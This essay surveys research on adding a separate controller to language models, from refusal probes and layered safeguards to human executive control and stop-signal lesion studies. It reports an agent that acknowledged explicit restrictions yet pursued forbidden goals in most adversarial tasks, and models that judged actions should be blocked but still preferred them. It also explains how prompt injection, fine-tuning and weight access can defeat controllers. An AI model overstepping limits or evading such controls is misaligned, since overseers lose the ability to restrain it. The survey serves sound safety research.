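# Can a separate internal controller make a language model reliably governable?

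## What a separate controller is and what it would have to do

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, but an unusual prompt or a little further training can make a model answer anyway. Some researchers therefore propose a separate controller, a distinct part of the model that decides when the rest may answer, must refuse or must change course. The idea is modelled on executive control in the human brain, the set of functions that restrain habit to keep behaviour in line with a goal. It is not yet known whether a controller would restrain a language model reliably. It might instead be another layer that some requests get past, a determined user overrides, or anyone with the model's files deletes.

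Suppose someone asks a model for step-by-step instructions for making a poison. The generator, the part that produces text, learned from many sets of instructions, so its most likely continuation of a clear how-to question is a clear answer. A second part, the controller, has to recognize what the request is for and stop the answer before the user sees it, even when the request is in a rare language or deep inside a long document. It also has to let the model answer a parent who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to a toddler.

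### How a language model produces text

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers (Jin et al., *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse*, 2026). A single stack of layers takes in the text so far and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains the process by following one token through the stack. The model first replaces the token with a long list of numbers, called an embedding, which reflects the token's general meaning and position but nothing about its neighbours. The list then passes through each layer in turn. In each layer, several attention heads add information from earlier tokens to the list, which is how "bank" comes to mean a riverbank when "water", "mud" and "fish" are nearby. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes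 each token's list separately.

An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at a given layer and token. Researchers treat it as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for directions that carry a meaning. Beckmann and Queloz describe a well-known case in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, where one direction tracked references to the Golden Gate Bridge across languages and in images. When experimenters forced the value along that direction to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it said it was the bridge. Anyone with access to the activations can therefore use a probe, which is a small classifier, to read a property from them, or steer the model by changing them while it runs, which changes what it writes.

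At the top of the stack sits the output head. It multiplies the last activation, h, by a large table of weights, W, adds a constant, b, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

P(next token | text so far) = softmax(W·h + b)

The softmax function makes every score positive and scales the scores to sum to one. The program picks one of the likely tokens, appends it to the text and runs the stack again. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that engineers can swap the head and keep everything below it, so a controller could in principle act at this last step and leave the rest of the model unchanged. But the ordinary loop contains no permission check. A model refuses by giving high probability to the tokens that begin a refusal, the same way it produces any other text.

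Mixture-of-experts models, a common design, have a small router that resembles a controller because it uses an activation to switch parts of the model on and off. These models replace a single MLP with several parallel networks, called "experts". The router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. But training shapes the router mainly to improve next-token prediction, so its selection determines which experts run and does not determine whether the answer should appear.

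### Refusal without a controller

A model that has only learned to predict text has broad abilities but does not consistently refuse requests. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) point out that whether and when a model refuses depends largely on later training, in which developers teach it to follow instructions and social norms. To find where in the model this training has its effect, they used two pairs of models. Both models in a pair had the same design, but only one had gone through safety training. The researchers copied selected weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from the safety-trained model into the other, then tested the modified model on prompts that the safety-trained model had refused and the other had originally answered.

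In one pair, copying all the MLP weights produced refusals on 19, 17 and 27 of 30 harmful prompts in three test sets. Copying all the attention weights produced 5, 2 and 10 refusals. When Zong and colleagues copied the MLP weights in blocks of four layers, the same block, fairly early in the model, gave the largest gain in all six of their searches. But in five of the six searches, copying in more safety-trained blocks could lower the number of refusals.

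Refusal in these models is thus spread unevenly through the weights, and the pieces depend on one another. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a compatible pattern in activations, where different kinds of refusal share a core of internal features and particular styles also have features of their own. Researchers have also found a refusal direction in activation space, along which refused and answered requests differ, but this is a pattern in the generator's own computation that no engineer designed as a unit. Because refusal shares its weights with everything else, later training can disturb it by accident. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that further training weakens safeguards even when the new task is harmless.

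A separate controller would have known inputs and outputs, and developers could test, update or replace it without retraining the generator. But being separate would also make it easier to remove.

### Detector, trigger and actuator

A controller needs a detector, which judges whether the situation calls for restraint, and an actuator, which changes the output. Between them it needs a trigger, the rule or connection by which the detector's reading sets the actuator going. All three are easy to point to in SafeSwitch, a system that Han, Qian and colleagues (2025) describe in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*. Its detector consists of two probes that read the generator's activations. One estimates the probability that the request is harmful, the other the probability that the model will comply, and the system multiplies the two:

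p(unsafe answer) = p(harmful request) × p(compliance)

The trigger is a threshold of 0.5, and the actuator is a "refusal head", an extra set of weights that raises the probability of refusal-related tokens. The system adds these weights to the ordinary output head only above the threshold.

Suppose the first probe gives the poison request 0.9. If the second gives 0.2, because the model is about to refuse anyway, the product is 0.18 and the system correctly does not intervene. If the second gives 0.8, the product is 0.72 and the refusal head turns on. But if both probes give 0.7, the product is only 0.49, so the model answers a request that is probably harmful, even though each reading was on the correct side of 0.5. Operators can lower the threshold, but the system will then refuse more harmless requests.

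Dividing the controller like this matters because there is now fairly direct evidence that, in language models, a correct judgement often does not lead to restraint. Han and colleagues plotted one model's activations in two dimensions and found that the line between safe and unsafe requests ran almost at right angles to the line between refused and answered ones. Such a plot discards most of the information in an activation, so it is suggestive at best. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) went further and intervened in *Says Block, Still Acts*. They gave three openly available models the same workplace scenarios in two forms, once as a question about whether to allow or block an action and once as a choice among actions. They found cases in which a model judged that an action should be blocked and still preferred it.

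A probe that Chen and colleagues trained on the models' states during judgement could still distinguish safe from unsafe when they applied it to the states during action. However, this information had little influence on what the models chose to do. Pushing the activations towards a "block" verdict changed the verdict strongly, but it moved the choice of action only 1.0 to 3.6 per cent as far as an equally large push aimed at the action itself. The researchers scored the models' preferences among fixed options and did not let agents run freely, so the size of the gap in real use is uncertain. Still, this is an example of a trigger failure, because restraint was needed and available but never started. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) reports a similar pattern for requests in some less-resourced languages, where the model represents the harm internally but its refusal mechanism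 remains "intact but untriggered".

This scheme resembles an older one from psychology. *Gubernaut* (2026), a paper on a controller for AI agents, takes it from Nelson and Narens, who described how people supervise their own memory. In their account, one level does the mental work and a second level supervises it. Monitoring information flows up and control signals flow down, and either flow can fail while the other still works.

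### Where a controller can sit

The simplest place to put a controller is outside the model, as a separate program that reads the user's request, the draft answer or both, and blocks what it classifies as harmful. It works with any generator, including one whose weights the operator cannot access, but it can use only the text. A controller can also read the generator's activations, as the probes in SafeSwitch do. This gives it information that never appears in the text, but it depends on the generator continuing to represent harm in the way the probe learned to recognise. Further training may change that representation.

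Other designs put the controller inside the model's layers, where an added module or steering signal alters activations partway through the network. This allows finer control than blocking, because the signal can redirect an answer before any of it is written. It also places the controller among the weights that anyone modifying the model would change. A controller can also have its own input channel, as in the MANCELLE models of Castillo and colleagues, where the generator reads control signals that its own text cannot change.

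Detector and actuator need not share an address. SafeSwitch reads activations in the layers and acts at the output head.

Rules written into the prompt are a borderline case. *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an AI agent reason through a layered set of written rules before every consequential action, and argues that this deliberation holds up better than an external filter. But the same language model proposes the action and checks it, and it receives the rules in the same stream of text as everything else. The paper acknowledges that hostile text can distort the check and that the same query can yield different verdicts on different runs. By the definition above, this system is a generator with good instructions and no separate controller.

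### Executive control in people

Friedman and Robbins (2021), in *The role of prefrontal cortex in cognitive control and executive function*, describe executive control as a process that favours goal-directed behaviour and counters automatic responses. The standard example is the Stroop task, in which a person sees the word "red" printed in green ink and has to name the ink colour. Reading is so practised that the word interferes, making answers slower and less accurate. Miller and Cohen's influential *An integrative theory of prefrontal cortex function* (2001) proposes that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, keeps the current goal active and sends signals that bias other regions towards it, so that the weaker habit of naming colours can override the stronger one of reading. In the simple version that Friedman and Robbins set out, the neighbouring anterior cingulate cortex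 detects the conflict and the prefrontal cortex resolves it, roles close to those of a detector and an actuator.

Researchers test executive control in three main ways, and each has a counterpart in language models. The first is to study which abilities are impaired in people with brain lesions; in a model, researchers can switch off a part, which is called ablation. The second is to add load by giving people more to keep in mind while they follow a rule; researchers can give a model a long context or many instructions at once. The third is to create conflict between a rule and a habitual response, as in the Stroop task; researchers can give a model an instruction that opposes the most likely continuation.

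An engineer can switch off one component of a model, measure the effect and switch it back on. Brain lesions are a far cruder way of removing a part. *White matter disconnection of left multiple demand network* mapped patients' injuries against their test scores and linked prefrontal damage to worse Stroop performance, but the correlation was 0.30, which leaves most of the difference between patients unexplained. The study also implicates damage to the connections between regions, so a patient may do badly even though the region itself has survived.

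Researchers disagree about how far the brain has a separate controller at all. Friedman and Robbins describe three views: the prefrontal cortex is one general-purpose system, its subregions do different jobs, or control emerges from the whole network and isn't located in any one region. *Cognitive control of behavior and hippocampal information processing without medial prefrontal cortex* turns the disagreement into a prediction about rats: if each brain network computes the control it needs locally, a rat should be able to lose part of its prefrontal cortex and keep its self-control. The brain and AI also differ in ways that no choice of test removes. Earl Miller, who co-developed the 2001 theory, stresses in an interview with Isaacs-Thomas (2026), *How Does the Brain Control Itself?*, that the brain exerts top-down influence all the time, even without sensory input, whereas AI responds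 to inputs. The analogy with the brain is a good source of experiments but poor evidence that a controller would work in a machine.

### What "governable" means

Li, Feng and Sun (2026) argue in *Position* that authorised people should be able to interrupt, override, redirect and constrain an AI system while it runs, and that the system should stay useful when nobody intervenes. They distinguish this from good behaviour on average, and illustrate the difference with an experiment. They gave 900 high-risk tasks, each with an explicit restriction, to an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and it pursued the forbidden goal in 63 per cent of them. With two different packages of added safety skills, it did so in 58 and 59 per cent. The tasks were adversarial by design, so these are not rates for everyday use. But in many of the failures, the agent acknowledged the restriction and carried on, treating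 it as a preference.

A controller makes a model governable, then, to the extent that it passes four tests:

1. It catches what it should. When a request or action calls for restraint, the detector registers it and restraint follows.
2. It holds under hostile or unusual input, including languages, formats and lengths that its designers did not have in mind.
3. It survives changes to the model's internals, whether an attacker makes them on purpose or a developer makes them while training the model for something else.
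4. It leaves harmless requests alone.

A system that refuses everything passes the first two tests, so a catch rate means little without the fourth. When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate controller can stop more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful, and a controller catches 99 per cent of those while wrongly stopping 1 per cent of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests, it stops 99 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones, or about ten harmless requests for every harmful one. Zong and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they copied weights from a safety-trained model into a model without that training. In the pair where copying the MLP weights restored the most refusals, it also caused refusals on 11 of 30 harmless prompts. Copying the attention weights restored far fewer refusals but caused none on the harmless prompts.

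How much the third test matters depends on who holds the weights. If a company runs the model on its own machines, outsiders can only send it text, and the main danger to the controller's internals is the company's next round of training. Once the weights are public, anyone with the skill can look for the controller and remove it, so even a perfect score on the other three tests helps only to the extent that the controller is hard to find and remove.

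## Theoretical arguments for and against separating control from generation

### The case for separation

When refusal is spread through a model's weights, developers cannot look up what the model will refuse. A separate controller would give them a known place to read the current rule, change it and log each decision.

Li and colleagues build on this point in their position paper by making effective controllability a requirement of safety. They list five properties that a high-risk system should have. Authority means that control signals outrank the task, and interruptibility means that a stop takes effect in time. Runtime enforceability means that limits bind while the system runs, whatever its training, and persistence means that those limits stay in force over many steps. Auditability means that people can check a log afterwards to see what happened. In the architecture they sketch, an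 agent cannot send an email or run code directly. Each such request goes through a control layer that can block or redirect it, or pause or end the whole run.

Li and colleagues argue that training models to defer is not enough, because training shapes what a model usually does, whereas control matters when the usual behaviour is wrong or contested. Their experiment gives this argument some support. In tasks that involved gathering information about internal systems, the agent pursued the forbidden goal 93 per cent of the time, and two packages of safety skills lowered this only to 90 and 91 per cent. An agent can make progress on such a task through small steps that each look acceptable, which is a reason for limits that persist across steps. But the researchers tested add-ons to an existing agent and have not built the control layer they recommend, so we don't yet know whether a separate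 controller would prevent these failures.

Separation could also protect the rule from the text that the model processes. An ordinary model receives the developer's instructions and, say, a web page as one stream of tokens, and the word "ignore" has the same embedding in both. Markers that label the developer's part are tokens too, so hostile text can imitate them, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) points out. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn this observation into a theorem. Suppose an ideal observer sees one activation and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely. The lowest error rate it can achieve is

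error = ½ × (1 − TV)

Here TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of activations, which is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, even the ideal observer is wrong 5 per cent of the time. Pant and colleagues add that attention carries untrusted text into the computation behind a refusal, and that training can cover only finitely many of the unlimited ways to encode a request. They conclude that no mechanism inside this shared pipeline can guarantee the same control decision for every encoding of a request.

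The theorem concerns guarantees and does not estimate how often a good defence would fail. Pant and colleagues also assume rather than prove the overlap for activations deep in the network. Still, their list of designs that escape the theorem is useful: separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, hard limits on which tokens can influence the control computation, and a policy engine outside the model that authorises actions. A probe on the generator's activations is not on the list, because everything it reads has come through the shared pipeline. A controller must therefore not only be separate from the generator but also keep untrusted text from reaching the part that holds the rule.

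The case for separation ultimately depends on the controller and the generator failing independently. If they fail for different reasons, harm occurs only when both fail at once. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they always fail together, in which case nine of the techniques add nothing.

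### A human blueprint for control from within

Bandara and colleagues also model their design on human self-control, but propose the opposite arrangement. They cite research on organisations which found that people follow a rule more reliably when they have internalised it than when they only fear being caught. In their scheme, the model's context window corresponds to working memory, a compliance check to inhibition, and referral to a human operator to asking a manager. The agent retrieves the rules that apply, reasons about them, and then proceeds, revises its plan or refers the decision to the operator. This design is attractive because an agent that reasons about a rule's purpose might apply it sensibly to a case the rule's author never imagined, which a fixed filter cannot do.

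Bandara and colleagues tried this on a group of agents that manage a supermarket supply chain, with ten runs in each of four scenarios. In one scenario, an agent planned a $45,000 order, although orders above $10,000 needed human approval. The agents decided correctly in 38 of the 40 runs, and the control added an average of 0.65 seconds to each action. With so few runs, the true error rate could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 17 per cent. The researchers did not run an external filter on the same scenarios, so they have not tested their claim that internal control is more robust.

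In both errors, the agent retrieved the right rules and noted the problem but still reached the wrong decision. One error occurred in the scenario with the $45,000 order, where a line of ordinary code comparing two numbers would have been enough. Bandara and colleagues recommend adding a deterministic layer where an application needs certainty. So even their blueprint supports a separate controller for rules that people can state exactly.

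### Parts in series and layers that fail together

A controller's parts work in series, so their failures accumulate. Suppose the detector catches 95 per cent of the cases that need restraint and the actuator then works 98 per cent of the time. The system restrains 0.95 × 0.98, or 93.1 per cent, of these cases. A perfect actuator would raise this only to 95 per cent. If the detector's verdict triggers the original actuator only 90 per cent of the time, the total drops from 93.1 to 83.8 per cent. Restraint must also arrive in time, which is why psychologists model stopping as a race between the action and the stop signal.

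The 98 per cent must be the actuator's success rate on the cases the detector caught, which may differ from its rate on all cases. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) illustrates the difference with a caregiver robot that has three safety layers. Taken separately, the layers succeed 95, 90 and 92 per cent of the time, and multiplying these rates gives a combined rate of 78.7 per cent. But if each layer removes some of the cases that would have defeated the next, the later two might succeed on 94 and 96 per cent of the cases that reach them, which raises the combined rate to 85.7 per cent. These numbers are hypothetical, and in another system the dependence between layers could lower the combined rate.

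Two complete controllers side by side are a different arrangement, because a harmful request gets through only if both miss it. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers that miss a share p₁ and p₂ of the same inputs:

both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If each layer misses 10 per cent of cases, both miss the same case 1 per cent of the time when their misses are unrelated (ρ = 0), 5.5 per cent when ρ is 0.5, and 10 per cent when ρ is 1. A higher correlation reduces the benefit of a second layer, but the second layer still helps if it catches anything the first misses.

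A controller that reads the generator's activations may well fail on the same inputs as the generator. If the generator does not represent a request in a rare language as harmful, a probe of its activations cannot detect the harm. Two controllers that read only text can also share a weakness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Telugu written in Latin letters, which an input classifier and an output classifier may both fail to parse. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that probes often learn trigger words and the phrasing of instructions instead of harmfulness. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, a probe scored the harmful prompt higher in 93 per cent of random pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt, but it blocked none of the prompts that an adversary had adapted to get past it.

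*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) provides the best measurement of shared failure in controllers for agents. Yang collected 560 proposed actions that should be blocked and tested whether several language models acting as judges, and a list of 174 text patterns, caught them. Two of the judges, both Claude models, each missed 10.5 per cent. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1 per cent of cases, but they did so in 5.2 per cent, a correlation of about 0.43. The pattern list missed 13.4 per cent, but the list and one of these judges both missed the same action in 1.3 per cent of cases, close to the 1.4 per cent that independence predicts.

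A cruder detector can therefore be the better one to pair with another. Yang also found that adding patterns for cloud services cut the list's own misses by 20 per cent but stopped none of the actions that any group of three judges had let through. These results come from fixed test cases with no adversary adapting to the controllers, and the 1.3 per cent figure is based on seven actions, too few to establish independence.

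Buying the second judge from a different company is not a reliable remedy. Yang found no clear advantage in it, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models had an average correlation of 0.77, against roughly 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Those models are now old, and forecasting differs from judging harm. It is also hard to tell why failures coincide. Some requests are difficult for any detector, and in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment this difficulty explained 71 per cent of the association among six of the seven safeguards. The cause matters less to someone deploying a system than the joint miss rate, which they can learn only by testing the layers together.

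### Rare harms and false alarms

As harmful requests become rarer, a larger share of the requests a controller blocks is harmless. If only 100 requests in a million are harmful, a controller that detects 99 per cent of them and has a 1 per cent false-alarm rate blocks 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones. That is about a hundred harmless requests for each harmful one, compared with ten in the earlier example, where one request in a thousand was harmful. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000 for the controller to block only one harmless request for each harmful one.

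Adding a second layer blocks more harmless requests if either layer can block on its own. If each layer had an independent false alarm rate of 1 per cent, the two would block about 19,900 harmless requests out of a million. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran seven safeguards as one system, it refused 83 per cent of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60 per cent predicted from measuring each safeguard separately. Ordinary users would see far fewer refusals, because many of the test prompts were harmless but resembled harmful ones.

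Operators can instead block a request only when both layers flag it. If the layers' errors are independent, they block only about 100 harmless requests and still catch 98 harmful ones. If their false alarms have a correlation of 0.5, they block about 5,050 harmless requests. Independence therefore matters as much for avoiding false alarms as for catching harm.

An alarm can also send a request to a person instead of blocking it, which makes a false alarm less disruptive for the user. This works only if someone is available to review the request. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human reviewer. It missed 1.4 per cent of the dangerous actions if those referrals count as caught, and 9.8 per cent if they do not. With the million requests above, reviewers would have to read about 10,100 to find 99 harmful ones.

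### What tells the controller to act?

If a controller steps in only when needed, something has to determine when that is. If that takes another controller, something must trigger that one too, and so on indefinitely. Cipolotti, Mole and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to theories of the human brain in *Cognitive control & the anterior cingulate cortex*, which also presents a study of patients with brain lesions. The usual answer is that the anterior cingulate cortex detects conflict and triggers control.

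Cipolotti and colleagues think this answer fails. They argue that something counts as a detector only if it could have missed what it detects, whereas neurons are just connected and do not observe one another. Conflict also depends on the goal. If someone typing "kilo" gets the last letter wrong, the error is no smaller when the wrong key is close to the right one. A useful conflict signal would therefore have to account for the person's goals and all the available actions, which is the problem the controller is supposed to solve.

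They also argue that a controller cannot learn independently of the parts it controls, because the consequences that show whether an action was right appear only after those parts have acted. On this view, every part of the system learns from the final result, and control belongs to the whole system.

The regress is easy to answer, at least for machines, because a simple detector need not be a second mind. A thermostat compares every reading with a set temperature without being told when to do so, and the probes and fixed threshold in SafeSwitch work the same way. People can also label examples as harmful or harmless before anyone builds the controller. These labels give the detector a standard by which it can be right or wrong, and let it learn from something outside the generator. Cipolotti and colleagues allow that engineers can train parts of an artificial network separately when they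 have external information, which the labels provide.

Those who argue against a separate controller also cite language models as proof that complex behaviour doesn't need one. Language models do support this claim for fluent dialogue. But reliably obeying a restriction is harder, and the agent that Li and colleagues tested failed to do so in most of their adversarial tasks.

The regress returns if the detector itself has to be intelligent. Yang's pattern list requires almost no intelligence, and it missed 52.9 per cent of dangerous actions in a set it was not written for. A detector that understands unfamiliar requests may need abilities close to the generator's. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, note that a filter as powerful as the model would itself need aligning. They also prove, under a cryptographic assumption, that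 for some models a much faster filter cannot distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. They prove a similar limit for filters on the model's answers, including filters that run longer than the model, in cases where harm is itself very hard to compute.

Ball and colleagues prove that no efficient filter working from outside can protect every possible model. Their conclusion that intelligence cannot be separated from judgement seems too strong, because the models in their proofs are contrived and the filters have no access to the models' internals. A controller with that access has more information, but it is also exposed to the generator's errors. This is the main theoretical difficulty for separation, and only measurements on real models can show how much control suffers from missing information and how much from exposure to errors.

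### What separation could guarantee, and against whom

Separation could guarantee that people who can only write input cannot change the rule. A one-way control channel would provide this guarantee inside the model. A policy engine outside the model could guarantee more for rules that ordinary code can check, for example that no payment above $10,000 leaves the account without approval, whatever the agent has read. Neither can guarantee that a detector classifies a request correctly, because the detector has to process the hostile text to judge it.

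The engineers who run a model, and anyone who breaks into the machine it runs on, can alter its activations. They can change what a probe reads or cancel what an actuator adds, so a controller inside the model can't guarantee anything against them. A separate program on a machine they do not control can still withhold an answer or refuse an action if every answer and action must pass through it, but it could not rely on any activations they send it.

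Anyone who can alter a model's weights, including anyone who downloads an open model, can run a copy without the controller. Separation then cannot guarantee anything about the text the copy produces, and can protect only things outside the copy, such as a database or a bank account that still requires the original controller's permission.

Changes to a model's weights can also cause harm by accident. Dung and Mai cite an experiment in which training models on the narrow task of writing insecure code made them behave badly in many unrelated areas. A developer who retrains only the generator can at least verify that the controller's weights have not changed. But a controller that reads the generator's activations will still need retesting.

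## What brain damage reveals about executive control

If people restrain themselves with a separate controller, damage to different parts of the brain should weaken restraint in different ways. Someone with a damaged detector could still stop but would fail to notice when to, while someone with a damaged actuator would know they had to stop but be unable to. To an observer, both would look like people who act when they should have stopped. Psychologists use a simple task and an accompanying mathematical model to help tell these cases apart.

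### The stop-signal task and the race model

In the stop-signal task, a person sees an arrow on a screen and presses the matching left or right key as fast as they can. On a minority of trials, a tone sounds shortly after the arrow appears, and the person must hold back the key press. Stopping is easy if the tone comes early and very hard if the finger is about to move.

The standard model treats each of these trials as a race between two processes. The arrow starts one that ends in a key press, and the tone starts another that cancels it. Matzke, Love and Heathcote (2016), in *A Bayesian approach for estimating the probability of trigger failures*, set out the rule that decides the race. The person stops if

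signal delay + stopping time < time to act

Suppose someone would press the key 650 milliseconds after the arrow appears and needs 230 milliseconds to stop once the tone sounds. If the tone sounds 400 milliseconds after the arrow, the stopping process finishes at 630, in time to prevent the key press. If it sounds after 450 milliseconds, the stopping process finishes at 680, which is 30 milliseconds too late, even though the person is just as good at stopping as before.

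Researchers can't measure the stopping time directly, because a successful stop produces no response. They infer it by adjusting the delay, which typically grows by 50 milliseconds after each successful stop and shrinks by 50 after each failure, until the person stops about half the time. The two processes then finish at about the same time on average. If the person usually responds at 650 milliseconds and the delay has settled around 420, the stopping time must be about 230.

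This calculation assumes that the tone always starts the stopping process. If the person's attention has drifted, the process may never start, and then its speed is irrelevant. Matzke and colleagues built such trigger failures into the model, which gives

P(stop) = (1 − P(trigger failure)) × P(signal delay + stopping time < time to act)

Someone who fails to trigger the stopping process on 16 per cent of trials can therefore stop on at most 84 per cent of them, however fast they are. Trigger failures also distort the estimate of stopping time. To stop on half of all trials, this person has to win the race on about 60 per cent of the trials where the stopping process does start. The procedure makes this possible by sounding the tone earlier. Subtracting the shorter delay gives a longer estimated stopping time, so someone who sometimes misses the tone appears to stop slowly.

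### Damage to the supposed brake

For years the leading candidate for the brain's stopping mechanism was the right inferior frontal gyrus, a fold of cortex low on the right side of the frontal lobe. Aron and colleagues had found that patients with damage there had longer stopping times, and an influential theory developed that the region acts as a brake on responses. But their calculation did not account for trigger failures. *Right inferior frontal gyrus damage is associated with impaired initiation* (Choo, Matzke and colleagues, 2022) repeated the study with a method that estimates trigger failures and stopping time separately.

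The study tested 16 patients with right inferior frontal damage, 16 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain, and 32 healthy people matched for age and sex. Everyone did 480 trials, 160 of them with a tone. The patients with right inferior frontal damage failed to trigger the stopping process on 16 per cent of tone trials, compared with 3 per cent for their healthy counterparts. The figure was 2 per cent for patients with damage elsewhere, so brain damage in general does not explain the result.

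The estimates are rough because the groups had only 16 people each. The 95 per cent interval for the difference between the right inferior frontal patients and their healthy counterparts is 1 to 27 percentage points, so the effect could be small. The difference between the two patient groups is better established, at 15 points (95 per cent interval 6 to 28).

The patients were also less slow to stop than they had first seemed. A conventional calculation put stopping time at 307 milliseconds for the right inferior frontal group and 231 for their healthy counterparts. Once the model allowed for trigger failures, the figures were 268 and 232, which roughly halved the gap. Choo and colleagues suspect that the remaining gap reflects slowness in registering the tone, because the patients' whole distribution of stopping times had shifted later without growing a longer tail. This is an inference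 from the shape of the distribution, and the data are also just about compatible with no remaining gap.

Choo and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the scalp (EEG) after the tone. In healthy people, a stop signal makes brief bursts of rhythmic activity, called beta bursts, more common over the frontal cortex. More bursts then follow over the areas that control movement, as these areas return to their inhibited resting state. The researchers treat the frontal burst as a sign that stopping has begun and the later bursts as a sign that it has taken effect. In the patients with right inferior frontal damage, frontal bursts were no more common on successful stops than on ordinary trials. But when a frontal burst did occur, the later bursts followed much as they did in healthy people. The researchers conclude that the right inferior frontal region helps to start the stopping process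 and that other structures, probably deep in the brain, carry it out.

The key presses support this conclusion better than the EEG does. The researchers looked for the later bursts only on trials where the patient stopped, and the actuator must have worked on those trials. The patients also stopped on about half of the tone trials without the usual rise in frontal bursts. Either stopping does not require these bursts, or scalp electrodes miss many of them.

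Still, the old view of the region as a brake is hard to maintain. In a controller's terms, the damage seems to have spared the actuator and impaired something upstream of it. Choo and colleagues leave open what was impaired. The region might specifically trigger stopping, or it might detect any striking event, such as a tone. It might even do both, since surprising events of all kinds briefly suppress movement.

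This uncertainty limits the comparison with language models. The models that Chen and colleagues tested judged an action to be wrong and still preferred it, so their detectors had worked. But the patients may not have noticed the tone. Asking them after each trial whether they had heard it would help settle the matter.

Healthy people have trigger failures too. *Reliability of triggering the stop process is related to prefrontal-subthalamic hyperdirect pathway* (Sebastian, Forstmann and Matzke, 2025) analysed brain scans of 113 healthy adults doing a similar task. On average, they failed to trigger on 10.5 per cent of tone trials. Individual estimates ranged from 2.5 to 45 per cent, but these are imprecise because each person had only 32 tone trials. People with more trigger failures had less activity in the subthalamic nucleus when they stopped successfully, and less in the substantia nigra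 when they failed to stop. Both are small structures deep in the brain. The subthalamic nucleus receives a direct connection from the prefrontal cortex, called the hyperdirect pathway, and passes signals to the substantia nigra, which can suppress movement.

So reliable stopping may depend on a whole pathway, with the right inferior frontal gyrus at one end. The evidence for this is modest, because the two correlations were close to −0.3, which accounts for less than a tenth of the variation between people, and the result for the right inferior frontal gyrus itself was inconclusive. The subthalamic result also can't show trigger failures as they happen, because it comes from trials where the person stopped, and a trigger failure can't occur on those trials. Sebastian and colleagues suggest that people who often have trigger failures are generally worse at registering that the signal matters.

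### Regions and the connections between them

Holding back a key press is a small part of executive control. To study broader abilities, researchers have compared where hundreds of patients had brain damage with how they scored on tests. They disagree about where control is located and how widely it is spread across the brain.

Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022), in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, make the strongest case for a fairly compact location. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems that prior knowledge doesn't help with. They tested it in 227 patients and 165 healthy people, using a standard puzzle test in which people pick the missing piece of a pattern. The healthy group solved 8.7 of the 12 puzzles on average. Patients with damage outside the frontal lobes solved 8.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Patients with left frontal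 damage solved 7.7, and those with right frontal damage solved 6.5.

When two brain areas appear together on a map of the damage behind low scores, the ability may need both, or the same strokes may tend to damage both. Cipolotti and colleagues therefore built a network model with a separate layer for each kind of link, to avoid mistaking patterns of damage for patterns of function. The areas that still mattered in this model were mostly in the right frontal lobe, with a weak contribution from the parietal lobe behind it.

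The same patients took the Hayling test, which is unusually similar to what a controller must do in a language model. A person hears a sentence with the last word missing and has to supply a word that doesn't fit, which means suppressing the obvious one. Patients with frontal damage made many more errors than the other groups, and those with right frontal damage did worst. Errors were associated with damage to an area that includes part of the right inferior frontal gyrus. The test doesn't show whether these patients never began to suppress the obvious word or began but didn't succeed.

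According to a rival theory, fluid intelligence and much of executive control depend on the "multiple demand" network, a set of frontal and parietal regions that become active in many kinds of difficult task. Cipolotti and colleagues found that damage to this network did not predict scores on their test of fluid intelligence. Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022), in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, used a different test with 32 patients and found that greater damage to the network was associated with lower scores (a correlation of −0.53).

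The two groups' results may conflict partly because they measured damage differently. Smith and colleagues used the volume of the network that a patient had lost. Cipolotti and colleagues used the share of the patient's lesion that lay inside the network. By that measure, a tiny lesion wholly inside the network scores 100 per cent, while a huge lesion half inside it scores 50 per cent despite destroying far more of the network. Cipolotti and colleagues also compared patients with and without damage to the network, but only 23 of the 176 patients with scans had no such damage. Their study is much larger and locates the deficit more carefully, but it does not refute the network theory.

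Another test of executive control, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, measures whether people can abandon a rule that no longer works. A person sorts cards by colour, shape or number. The examiner never states the rule and says only "right" or "wrong". After ten correct answers in a row, the examiner changes the rule without warning. Some people keep sorting by the old rule even though the examiner repeatedly tells them they are wrong. Psychologists call this perseveration.

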